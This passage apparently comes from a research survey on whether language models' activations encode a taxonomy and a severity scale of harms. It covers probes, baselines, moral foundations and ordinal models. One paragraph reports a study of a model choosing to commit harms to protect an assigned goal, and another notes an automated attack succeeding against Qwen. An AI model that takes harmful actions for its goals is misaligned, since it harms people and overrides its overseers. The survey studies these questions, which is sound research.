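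The probes are also similar in the words they respond to. The team scored the words in 300 prompts from a toxicity dataset and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

Interventions on the model didn't distinguish the categories either. Deleting all 55 directions from Llama's activations raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 89% to 91%, and deleting only the dominant direction had the same effect. Pushing activations along the dominant direction could make every response safe, but it slightly reduced general ability. In Qwen, an automated attack succeeded every time with or without the same kind of push. These results concern harm in general, since no experiment tested whether, for example, the direction for scams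 affects responses about scams in particular.

The dataset also groups the 55 subcategories into broader categories, so the team tested whether the weight vectors reflect this hierarchy. They clustered the vectors with k-means, which groups nearby vectors, and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the broader categories. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Across Llama's 32 layers, it averaged 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.072.

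So the probes for related harms were no more alike than those for unrelated harms. Llama may still have a hierarchy of harms, though. Ten prompts are very few for estimating 4,096 weights, so most of the differences between probes may be noise, and clusters formed from noise would not match any taxonomy. The team also says that its method may not find the exact direction for each subcategory.

### How a shared baseline creates a shared direction

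The difference-of-means direction for harm category i is dᵢ = mᵢ − s, where mᵢ is the category's average activation and s is the average for safe prompts. Now suppose that the categories have nothing in common: all the mᵢ and s are perpendicular to each other, and all have length 1. For two different categories,

dᵢ·dⱼ = mᵢ·mⱼ − mᵢ·s − s·mⱼ + s·s = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

|dᵢ|² = |mᵢ|² + |s|² = 2

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = 1/2

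The directions have a cosine of 0.5 only because they start from the same point. A researcher who compared this value with the near-zero cosines of random vectors would wrongly conclude that the two harms are related.

The effect also occurs with trained probes. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six unrelated properties of text, such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality. When all six probes used the same 40 neutral sentences as the contrast, the average cosine between them was 0.53. When each sentence had its own matched neutral partner, it was 0.013.

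A cosine of 0.5 is too low to explain why Shah and colleagues found 95% of the energy in the largest component. If k directions have equal length and the same cosine c with each other, the largest component holds a share (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of the energy. For 55 directions with a cosine of 0.5, that share is 51%. A share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95.

A shared baseline can have a stronger effect if the safe prompts are far from all the harmful ones. Let m̄ be the average of the category averages. Each direction then splits into two parts:

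dᵢ = (m̄ − s) + (mᵢ − m̄)

The first part is the same for every category. Let D be its length and σ the typical (root-mean-square) length of the second part. The largest component then holds at least D²/(D² + σ²) of the energy, which reaches 95% when D is about 4.4 times σ. Alpaca's prompts differ from harmful questions in topic, sentence form and source, so D can be large for reasons unrelated to harm. With only ten safe prompts, random error in their average also affects every direction. A real harm component would increase D as well, so these causes can't be distinguished from the 95% figure. This calculation is only a guide for the 55 probes, because probe weights are not exactly differences between averages.

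Even a perfect hierarchy can look like a single direction. If we add a seventh axis to the toy harm tree, which has one axis per edge, and place the safe average along that axis at distance 2 from the root, one component holds 79% of the energy of the four leaf directions. The leaves still reproduce the tree exactly.

Centring solves the problem. It subtracts the average of all the category directions from each one, and s cancels:

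dᵢ − d̄ = (mᵢ − s) − (m̄ − s) = mᵢ − m̄

The result is the same as measuring each category from the average of all harmful examples, with equal weight for each category. In the toy tree, centring makes the branches much easier to see:

| Pair of leaves | Cosine from the safe average | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Refund claim and pension theft | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Refund claim and either violent act | 0.67 | −0.60 |

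Centring has to come before any scaling to length 1, or s will no longer cancel. It also changes the cosine to expect between unrelated categories. In the perpendicular example, the cosine after centring is −1/(k − 1) for k categories, which is −0.02 for 55 categories but −0.17 for seven. Centring removes anything that all harms really have in common, but a test of hierarchy doesn't need that component because every category in the taxonomy falls under harm.

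Subtracting a shared baseline doesn't change the distances between categories, since dᵢ − dⱼ = mᵢ − mⱼ. K-means relies on those distances, so a component common to all 55 probes may explain why they look alike, but it can't explain why their clusters failed to match the broader categories.

### Seven categories over the course of training

In a research report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm categories through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They used 39 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each of seven categories in the BeaverTails dataset, they averaged the activations of 1,000 prompts at layer 15 and subtracted the average for Alpaca prompts.

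The directions never merged into one. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime, and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. Privacy violations were furthest from it, with hate speech and discrimination in between.

Part of this arrangement was already visible at step 0, before any training. A network with random weights has learned nothing about crime or privacy, but it still gives similar activations to prompts that contain similar tokens. The similarities at step 0 therefore reflect the wording, length and format of the prompts. Some may also come from overlapping labels. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that BeaverTails can give one item several labels. A prompt labelled as both violence and drugs pulls the averages for those two categories together, even in an untrained network.

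The clusters in the finished model are therefore not evidence of a learned hierarchy on their own. The initial pattern has some meaning because related harms tend to use related words, but a word count could find it without a language model. Evidence of learning has to come from changes after step 0. The largest change happened in the first 100,000 steps, and the pattern was mostly stable afterwards. When training on example answers began, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction. To test for a learned taxonomy, one could check whether related categories moved toward each other during training more than unrelated ones did.

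The baseline may also explain why privacy has low similarity to the other categories. If a category's prompts resemble harmless requests, their average is close to the safe average, so the category's direction contains less of the component that the others share. Its cosine with every other category is then low, even if it belongs to the same branch as one of them. Centring the directions would show whether privacy is a separate branch or just closer to ordinary questions.

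Maruyama and Pace also had a language model reword the test prompts using different vocabulary. In early checkpoints, this lowered the AUROC for some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near the maximum even in the untrained model, so something other than vocabulary still distinguished those prompts.

### Moral foundations

Research on moral concepts has tested a grouping more directly. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, proposes that moral judgement draws on several concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. These form a small taxonomy with two branches. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups.

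Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per moral foundation on three open models. Each moral sentence had a neutral partner with similar length, grammar and topic, which avoids the shared baseline. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for unrelated control properties. The foundations therefore have distinct directions that partly overlap. The overlap may reflect morality itself or just emotional charge, since the control properties don't rule out the latter.

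The matched pairs also removed the signal from the untrained model. At step 0, the probes had an accuracy of 0.51, which is chance, and the average cosine was 0.06. By step 5,000, accuracy was 0.97 and the average cosine was 0.34. In the OLMo 3 study, by contrast, probes for harm categories separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts almost perfectly near the start of training. A study of harm categories could also use matched pairs, so that any structure it found would have to come from training.

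The directions did not support the theory's two groups. Care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, clustered together most often, at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson also compared the theory's grouping with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions in total, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, and the actual values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, and it can't rule out a weak effect.

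In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models, the base and chat versions of seven. They derived directions by contrasting each foundation with the others or with breaches of social norms, then measured how far apart labelled Reddit posts lay along them. They also did not find the theory's groups. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart across all 14 models, but sanctity, which the theory groups with them, was separate in 12. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models.

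In both studies, loyalty and authority are close, at least at the middle layer where Reblitz-Richardson shows the clustering. Sanctity pairs with care in one study but is mostly isolated in the other. The arrangement seems to depend on the contrast, the texts and the model, so a researcher who studied harms using only one of each could easily mistake a pattern specific to that setup for a general one.

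A mismatch with the theory may also result from a flaw in the theory. Yu and colleagues point out that the two groups don't appear consistently in questionnaires from different cultures. Similarly, a model could organise harms in a stable hierarchy that no developer's taxonomy matches.

Clustering can also miss information that a probe easily detects. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations of moral sentences without labels, the clusters hardly matched the moral foundations (agreement was at most 0.032, where 1 is perfect), although probes separated each foundation from neutral text almost perfectly. Clustering follows the largest differences between activations, which may be differences in style or topic. The near-zero scores for the 55 harm probes could have a similar cause.

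### Dangerous words and dangerous actions

Some instructions to a robot are openly dangerous, such as "ignite the curtain". Others sound harmless but are dangerous to carry out, such as "microwave an egg". In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent these two kinds of danger differently. (A different team wrote *False Sense of Security*.) They trained one probe to distinguish 113 openly dangerous tasks from 300 safe ones, and another to distinguish 187 harmless-sounding but dangerous tasks from the same 300.

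In Qwen2.5-3B, the angle between the two probes was 76° (a cosine of 0.24). For comparison, the team split the 300 dangerous tasks at random into groups of 113 and 187 and trained new pairs of probes. Although the two groups now had the same mix of dangers, the probes were still about 60° apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6°. An angle of 60° is therefore not evidence of two separate concepts, since it comes mostly from estimating many weights from few examples. No random split reached 76°, so the two kinds of danger do differ by more than noise.

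The difference could still come from wording, because openly dangerous tasks contain alarming words. A classifier based on word counts separated safe from unsafe tasks with 79.8% accuracy on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore built a set of 10,000 instructions in which danger depends on the combination of an object and a place, and a word-count classifier performed at chance on it. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.718 on combinations it hadn't seen, so the model encodes something about physical danger beyond which words appear. However, the 76° angle comes from the original benchmark, so it could still reflect wording.

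Showing a hierarchy requires at least three categories, two of which are closer to each other than to the third.

### Categories at different layers

Harm categories also become visible at different depths. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, computed one general harm direction per layer and recorded the first layer at which a prompt's score passed a threshold. These are the averages:

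| Category | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattacks | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Direct harmful requests | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

The order is the same in both models, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the scores come from one direction for all harms, so they measure when a category starts to resemble the average harmful prompt, not when the model separates categories from each other. Stereotypes may appear late because they have little in common with the other harms. Also, jailbreaks and direct requests are ways of asking, so either can involve any kind of harm.

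A hierarchy could still develop across layers. For example, a model might separate fraud from violence in early layers and refund claims from pension theft in later ones. Testing this would require comparing the categories at each layer.

### A direct test of hierarchy

The methods in these studies can be combined into a test of whether activations follow a given taxonomy:

1. Collect many prompts for each leaf of the taxonomy, from several sources, with the same range of sentence forms. Leave out categories with two parents or analyse them separately.
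2. Choose a layer in advance, or correct for trying several. Average each leaf's activations and centre the averages on the mean of all leaves.
3. Compute the squared distance between every pair of leaves and compare it with the number of steps between them in the tree.
4. Repeat the comparison with permuted taxonomies, which assign the leaves to random parents but keep the branch sizes. The p-value is the share of all assignments that fit at least as well as the real one.
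5. Hold out one leaf at a time and check whether it lies closer to the other leaves of its own branch than to those of other branches.
6. Run the same test on an untrained copy of the model and on word counts, and check that the trained model does better.

Noise needs attention in the third step. An error in an average makes squared distances too large, since squared errors can't cancel. One solution is to split each leaf's prompts into halves A and B and compute

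(mᵢᴬ − mⱼᴬ)·(mᵢᴮ − mⱼᴮ)

The errors in the two halves are independent, so this product equals the true squared distance on average.

The four leaves of the toy tree can form two pairs in three ways. We score each grouping by subtracting the average squared distance within pairs from the average squared distance between pairs, so a higher score means a better fit. The first column uses the vectors with one axis per edge, and the second adds a severity axis graded from 1 to 4.

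| Grouping | Tree only | Tree and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Refund and pension; threat and attack (the taxonomy) | 2 | 1 |
| Refund and threat; pension and attack | −1 | 2.5 |
| Refund and attack; pension and threat | −1 | −3.5 |

Without severity, the real taxonomy fits best. The held-out check also passes, since the pension theft is closer to the refund claim than to either violent act. But only three groupings are possible, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3. Two branches of four leaves each would allow 35 groupings and a p-value as low as 0.029, and three branches of three leaves each would allow 280 groupings.

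When severity is added, the best grouping puts the two mild harms in one pair and the two grave harms in the other, although the full tree is still present. The held-out check also fails, because the pension theft is now closer to either violent act (squared distance 5) than to the refund claim (squared distance 6). A negative result could therefore mean that severity, or some other property, varies more than the taxonomy does.

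Including severity in the comparison solves the problem. In the toy tree, regressing squared distance on tree steps and squared grade difference recovers a weight of 1 for each, which shows that the vectors encode both structures. The permutation test can then use the weight on tree steps instead of the raw distances. Real data would need enough leaves to separate the two effects.

The test can also give a false positive if one person wrote all the fraud prompts and another wrote all the violent ones, because differences in writing style alone would then make the real taxonomy score higher than the permuted ones. Comparing word counts might not reveal these differences, so each branch needs prompts from several writers.

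The test compares leaf categories with each other, so it doesn't need a single vector for a parent category. A parent category may be too varied for one vector to describe. Using a frozen text encoder, Li and colleagues detected sexual content with an AUROC of 0.96 but illegal acts with only 0.80. They attribute the gap to variety, since "illegal acts" combines five dissimilar subcategories, though sexual content also has more distinctive vocabulary.

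None of the studies described here ran this full test on harms. The clustering by Shah and colleagues comes closest, but it has no permuted taxonomies, held-out subcategories or control for severity. Its 55 subcategories would be enough for the permutation test. The main problem is that ten prompts per subcategory are too few to measure the distances reliably.

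## Reading severity from activations

In the toy tree, adding a severity axis was enough to stop a distance test from detecting the taxonomy. Real activations may or may not have such an axis. The many probes that separate harmful from harmless text can't show whether they do, because the probes' training labels contain no information about severity.

### Class membership and degree

A logistic probe computes a score, s = w·h + b, from an activation h and converts it into the probability that the text is harmful, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the training data contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, s estimates the logarithm of how many times more common h is among harmful texts than among harmless ones.

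Suppose the features of a blatant insult are 200 times as common in harmful texts as in harmless ones, while those of a quietly worded request for an undetectable poison are only three times as common. The ideal scores are then ln 200 ≈ 5.3 for the insult and ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for the request. Both scores correctly measure the evidence of harm, but the insult scores higher than the lethal request. Wording seems to affect real probes in a similar way, since those Tsatsos tested often flagged benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

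Training doesn't correct the order of the harmful texts' scores. It minimises the sum of ln(1 + e^(−s)) over the harmful texts plus the sum of ln(1 + e^s) over the harmless ones, where s is a text's score. Swapping the scores of the refund claim and the mass-casualty attack would change neither sum. The score may still correlate with severity if the most severe harms happen to have the most distinctive wording, but testing for that correlation requires labels that grade severity.

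### An ordinal probe

An ordinal model uses graded labels without assuming that the grades are evenly spaced. *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) describes the standard version, the proportional odds model, which dates from 1980. Applied to an activation h, it is

P(grade ≤ k) = σ(θₖ − w·h)

The weights w give each text one severity score, w·h, and the cut points θ₁ < θ₂ < … divide the scores into grades. The probability of exactly grade k is P(grade ≤ k) − P(grade ≤ k − 1).

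For example, suppose a scale from 1 to 4 has cut points at 0, 2 and 5. A text with a score of 3 has a probability of σ(−3) ≈ 0.05 of being grade 1, σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 of being at most grade 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88 of being at most grade 3. Grade 3 is the most likely, at 0.61. The interval for grade 3 is wider than the one for grade 2, whereas ordinary regression on the grade numbers assumes equal spacing. A classifier that treats the grades as unrelated labels would allow unequal intervals, but it would fit a separate direction for each grade.

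The model assumes that one direction works at every cut point, so raising w·h by 1 multiplies the odds of exceeding any grade, mild or severe, by e ≈ 2.7. To test this assumption, one can train a separate yes-or-no probe at each cut point and compare the probes' directions. If the direction separating harmless from mild differs from the one separating severe from catastrophic by more than sampling noise would produce, severity isn't encoded along a single direction.

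Choosing the right model doesn't protect against shortcuts in the data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) fitted linear, ordinal and logistic probes, among others, to essays graded for language proficiency, and found that they failed to generalize from one corpus to another.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the grades, but harmless texts can inflate it. Suppose half of a dataset is harmless and the other half is spread evenly over four grades of harm. A detector that gives all harmless texts one score and all harmful texts a higher one has a rank correlation of 0.93, even though it doesn't distinguish between degrees of harm. The correlation should therefore be calculated on harmful texts only.

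Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each grade, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. A third measure is the share of text pairs with different grades that the probe puts in the right order. It is calculated separately for pairs within a category and pairs across categories. In the toy taxonomy, the probe that detects only the category gets three of the four cross-category pairs right, but it can't order the pairs within a category. Cross-category pairs are only meaningful if the categories use the same grading scale.

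### BRACE and the 91% figure

*Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that pretrained models encode severity. Its system, BRACE, predicts the topic, type of harm and severity grade (0 to 4) of a chat dialogue. Yu and colleagues also trained linear probes for severity on two frozen text encoders. On 9,000 test dialogues, the probes predicted the right grade 91.7% and 91.4% of the time. BRACE, which retrains the encoder, was right about 82% of the time with either encoder. Yu and colleagues conclude that severity is "naturally encoded" in pretrained models and that learning to distinguish types of harm partly overwrites it.

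These are the shares of each grade in the full corpus of 60,000 dialogues:

| Grade | Share |
|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 39.8% |
| 1 (mild) | 51.4% |
| 2 (moderate) | 3.2% |
| 3 (severe) | 0.9% |
| 4 (critical) | 4.6% |

Grades 0 (normal) and 1 (mild) make up 91.2% of the corpus. If the test set has the same shares, a classifier that separates normal from mild perfectly but labels every moderate, severe or critical dialogue as mild would be 91.2% accurate. The probes are at most half a percentage point more accurate than that.

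Such a classifier would have an F1 of 1 for grade 0, about 0.92 for grade 1 and 0 for the other three, which gives a macro F1 of 0.38. The real probes may have done better, for instance by confusing some normal and mild dialogues while catching most of the critical ones, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they did. The paper lists per-grade F1 among its measures but reports neither per-grade nor macro F1 for the probes.

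It does report macro F1, which counts every severity grade equally, for five fine-tuned models on a separate test of 1,000 dialogues. Their scores range from 0.357 to 0.463, so models trained on this task can grade severity poorly by that measure. These scores aren't estimates of how the probes would score, because the models and data differ.

The probes' advantage over BRACE may come from detecting harm rather than from grading its severity. The share of dialogues at grade 0 equals the share labelled benign, so the two labels appear to coincide. If so, a probe that grades 91.7% of dialogues correctly must also classify at least that many correctly as harmful or benign. BRACE, with an encoder of similar size, has an F1 of 0.877 on this binary task, which corresponds to an accuracy of 83% to 87% because 60.2% of dialogues are harmful. The frozen probe would therefore also beat BRACE at harm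 detection, and a loss of information about degree doesn't explain that. Another possibility is that BRACE predicts the rare grades more often, which can lower accuracy while raising macro F1.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the probes detect the intensity and emotional charge of a text. If so, the probes have the weakness described above, because an insult is more emotionally charged than a calm request for poison. The team's test of context is another reason for caution. They wrote 60 pairs of dialogues that end with the same message, where one dialogue endorses a harm and the other reports or opposes it. Their fine-tuned models classified both dialogues correctly in at most two pairs.

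### Human ratings in PluriHarms

Most severity datasets have few cases between harmless and clearly harmful. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from benign to unmistakably harmful, and chose 150 of these, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 from 0 to 100.

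Raters agreed about the extremes, giving three clearly harmful check prompts an average of 92 and three clearly benign ones an average of 7. They disagreed most about prompts with intended levels between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. Across all prompts, the rank correlation between intended level and human rating was 0.59.

The paper gives no agreement coefficient, but its prediction experiments roughly indicate how much the raters differ. GPT-4.1 was given 100 prompts with their average ratings, and its predictions of individual people's ratings on new prompts were off by 25.4 points on average. The error fell to 19.6 points when it was given the person's own ratings instead. Part of the disagreement is therefore consistent across prompts, and a single severity score per text can't capture it.

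Li and colleagues also tested how much of the variation in ratings a model's activations could explain. They averaged the final-layer activations of Qwen3-4B over each prompt's tokens and reduced them to principal components. A regression on 42 components explained 33.9% of the variation (R² = 0.339), compared with 27.3% for 42 interpretable features, such as whether a prompt involves harm to children. A regression on 70 components, selected from 119, explained 39.1%.

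The paper doesn't report testing these regressions on new prompts, which is a serious gap with only 150 prompts. Ordinary regression on p columns of random numbers explains, on average, p/149 of the variation among 150 prompt averages, which is 28% for 42 columns and 47% for 70. The comparison isn't exact, because the team's method penalises extra predictors and may have used individual ratings. But all 100 ratings of a prompt share one activation, so the regression still has only 150 distinct inputs.

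The team treats 0.391 as a practical upper limit for linear models of this kind. The figure comes from one layer of one small model and one way of averaging tokens, so it isn't a limit for activations in general. Harm category could also explain part of the fit, since raters scored prompts involving children, self-harm and crime higher than prompts about psychological or social harm.

In a related experiment, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how people rate texts on ten moral dimensions, and tested them on held-out data. Probes on the best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached an R² of 0.26 overall and 0.34 for care and harm, the highest of any moral foundation. These probes can therefore recover some graded moral information from new texts, but they miss most of the variation in human judgement.

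PluriHarms also offers a test of whether a detector's confidence can stand in for severity. WildGuard, a guard model trained on yes-or-no labels, gave probabilities of harm that differed from people's ratings by 36.4 points on average, while random guesses differed by 38.6. If the random guesses were uniform, that second figure implies that answering "50" every time would miss by at most 36.9 points, so WildGuard's confidence was hardly more accurate than a constant. GPT-4.1, asked directly for a rating, missed by 26.3 points. However, the average error depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so a detector that ranked every prompt perfectly but only gave probabilities near 0 and 1 would also have large errors.

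### A severity scale in a model's choices

Models can rank harms consistently when someone asks them to. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct pairs from a list of 18 harms and asked which was more severe. They read the probabilities of the two possible answers and averaged them over several versions of the question. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each harm i a number vᵢ such that

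P(i is judged worse than j) = σ(vᵢ − vⱼ)

The order of these numbers matched the model's choice in 98% of pairs, or about 150 out of 153. The mismatches involved harms that the model rated as nearly equal. If the model's choices had often been circular, with A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, no single scale could have matched them this well.

The scale also predicted a different kind of choice. The researchers told the model that it could protect an assigned goal only by committing one of the harms, and they paired each of 14 goals with all 18 harms. The severity scale alone explained 30% of the variation in held-out cases, and adding a similar scale for the importance of the goals raised this to 56%. The ranking therefore isn't just a product of the comparison question, though the form of the question still matters. When the researchers put 94 of these conflicts into fictional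 scenarios, the order of the model's preferences stayed only roughly the same (rank correlation 0.69).

None of this shows that severity lies along a line in the model's activations. Consistent choices require only that the model can work out a number for each harm, and the calculation needn't be linear. Suppose the four toy harms sit at the corners of a square:

| Harm | Position | Severity |
|---|---|---|
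| False refund claim | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Threatening message | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Theft of a pension | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Mass-casualty attack | (0, 1) | 4 |

A small nonlinear network could get every comparison right by reading the correct grade from each corner, but no linear score can. With the refund claim's score set to zero, the threat's linear score is the sum of the scores for the pension theft and the attack. If both are positive, the threat gets the highest severity score of the four.

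Both harms also appeared in the same prompt, so the model could have compared them directly, and it may not compute a severity for a harm that appears alone. A successful linear fit to these 18 harms would not prove much either, since a probe can fit any ordering of so few points.

Research on preferences shows how severity could be read from activations. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a scale to language models' choices between outcomes and trained linear probes to predict each outcome's place on it from the hidden states. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did something similar for choices between tasks, with stronger checks. It tested the probe on separate tasks, compared it with a text encoder to see how much the content alone explained, and showed that steering along the probe's direction changed the model's choices. The same method would work with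 the question "which is worse?", but preference differs from severity, because a model may prefer one harmless task to another without judging either harmful.

### Number magnitude

The most detailed evidence on graded quantities concerns the size of numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models space numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), by Jon-Paul Cacioli, found that the logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between activations, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%.

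On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, and more than 20 times as long as the step from 900 to 1,000. Linear probes can still predict the number itself, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) instead trained its linear probes to predict the logarithm.

If models compress severity in a similar way, the difference between one death and ten might be as large as that between a hundred and a thousand. An ordinal probe could accommodate this by moving its cut points, whereas ordinary regression would fit equal steps. But a probe's success on texts with different death tolls might only show that the model encodes numbers.

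Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, also measured how much a number's activation varies with the sentence around it, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five sentences, in three models. Variation along the main magnitude direction shrank as the numbers grew. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was proportional to about n^(−0.19), so it was roughly a quarter as large at 1,000 as at 1. Activations for common numbers varied more than those for rare ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 between variability and frequency in text. Cacioli attributes this to common numbers appearing in a wider range of contexts. Similarly, if texts about catastrophic harm are rare and formulaic, their activations could cluster tightly, and a probe may identify them easily because of their uniform style.

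### Intensity words

Words such as "slightly" and "drastically" also form a rough scale. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) used ten intensity words to tell Claude Haiku 4.5 how much more time architects should spend on innovation, and recorded the share of time it allocated. The ten words produced only five different median allocations. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and the strongest words gave 70%. The allocations had a rank correlation of 0.845 with Tabach's own ordering of the words, which no human survey had validated.

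Context could remove even these differences. When the prompt said the current share was 75%, all ten words led to a median of 80%. A model asked to grade severity might likewise use only a few of the available levels, or change its grades with the situation.

A model's activations can encode finer distinctions than its output shows. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear probes on models that process images and text, using four datasets with ordered labels, including one of face photos grouped by age. In the best setup, the rank correlations between the probes' predictions and the labels were 0.756 to 0.938, even where the models' answers got the order wrong. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) makes a similar claim about text. It fitted ordinal probes to experts' 1-to-5 ratings of summaries and tested them on 320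 summaries.

The prompt affects what a probe can find. On the dataset with the weakest results in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, rank correlations were 0.255 to 0.365 under a neutral prompt and 0.756 to 0.758 when the prompt described the scale and the answer format. A model might therefore compute a grade mainly when asked for one. A severity probe that works while the model is grading a request may fail while the model is answering it.

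### An experiment with matched texts

None of the studies described here tests whether a direction tracks severity when everything else stays the same. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) is the closest in design. It trained probes to read a four-level grade of evidence from a model's hidden states, and reported a rank correlation as well as accuracy for each grade. It also fitted a single grade direction and used it for steering. An experiment on harm could follow the same plan, with texts that rule out more of the shortcuts.

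It would start with pairs of requests that share a topic, a sentence form and most of their words, and differ in one detail that changes the severity. Each pair needs a harmless counterpart with the same change:

| Detail | Milder and graver harm | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Trick a relative out of $50, or out of their life savings | Help a relative invest $50, or their life savings |
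| Victim | Frighten an adult neighbour, or a small child next door | Greet an adult neighbour, or a small child next door |
| Permanence | Hide a colleague's files for a day, or destroy them for good | Archive my own files for a day, or delete them for good |

If a probe's score rises as much for the harmless pairs as for the harmful ones, the probe is measuring amounts, ages or permanence instead of harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used comparable criteria to judge seven pairs of very similar harmful prompts. A request that targets younger children should count as worse than one that targets teenagers, and a request for all of a student's personal details as worse than one for grades alone. Two prompts that differ only in technical wording should get the same grade. Such pairs make a good control because the probe's score shouldn't change between them. Several people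 should rank each pair so that researchers can set aside those the rankers disagree on.

The probe can learn from differences within pairs:

P(a is graver than b) = σ(w·(hₐ − h_b))

Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever they have in common, such as a component for the topic. The researchers would train w on some categories and details and test it on others, for example training on fraud and testing on violence, and training on amounts and testing on victims. Guessing gets at least 26 of 40 new pairs right only 4% of the time.

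Success on this test would show that severity increases in a similar direction in different categories, but not that the categories share a scale. A grade 3 fraud might still score below a grade 1 threat if each category starts from a different level. Comparing w·h for texts from different categories that people rate as equally severe would test for a shared scale.

A severity probe needs a separate test for whether it responds to unrelated kinds of badness, such as bad grammar. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good. Its materials include sentences that vary in both morality and grammar. As errors accumulated in a sentence about watching television instead of going to an optional work event, people's grammar ratings fell from 8.76 to −7.07, but their moral ratings stayed between −0.75 and 0.70. A severity probe's scores should likewise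 change little when only spelling and grammar change.

The researchers should also read activations at several points, including after the model has reasoned about the request. In *From Triage to Impact* (Kalhor, Kamandloo et al., 2026), language models graded Persian hate speech on four levels of severity, and did substantially better when they first identified the target, the tactic and the underlying narrative. Part of this gain may come from the labels, since a language model had produced most of them by working through the same steps. But if models do need such reasoning to judge severity, a probe on the last token of the request could miss it.

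In the final part, an intervention, the researchers would use Jaipersaud and Creager's comparison question and change the activations only at the tokens that describe one of the two harms. If they move the pension theft a small step down the severity direction, the model should judge it milder than the threatening message. After a larger step, the model should also judge the theft milder than the refund claim. It should still describe the theft as fraud, and steps of the same length in random directions should not have these effects. These comparisons are more informative than refusal, which may change only once, at a threshold.

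The step sizes have to be the same for every text. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) studied how strongly words such as "some" suggest "not all", which varies by word. When Cho shifted every item's activations by the same amount, the items' original order disappeared, with rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.05 in four models. When stronger grades got larger steps, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.39. But Cho had supplied the gradation through the step sizes, so the result is weak evidence that the models contain it. Cho also only compared shifted copies of the activations with other vectors, and did not run the rest of the model from the shifted state.

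A severity experiment would have to let the model continue after the intervention, then repeat the intervention while the model answers the request itself. If the model's severity comparisons change but its answers don't, it uses the direction to judge severity when asked, but not to decide how to respond.

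## Hyperbolic models trained to separate safe from unsafe content

Developers can impose structure on a model during training instead of searching for it in a finished model. HySAC does this for images and captions by placing safe content near the centre of a hyperbolic space and unsafe content further out. Most of its gain seems to come from one training loss and from moving each query before the search, so its results are weaker evidence for hyperbolic geometry in safety work than they first appear.

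### How HySAC works

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, start from CLIP's image and text encoders and fine-tune both. Their dataset, ViSU, has about 165,000 quadruplets, each with a safe caption, a safe image, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The unsafe half covers 20 categories, including hate, theft, weapons and cruelty. Training has three parts:

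1. Each encoder produces a flat vector. HySAC rescales it and applies the exponential map, which places it on the hyperboloid of the Lorentz model.
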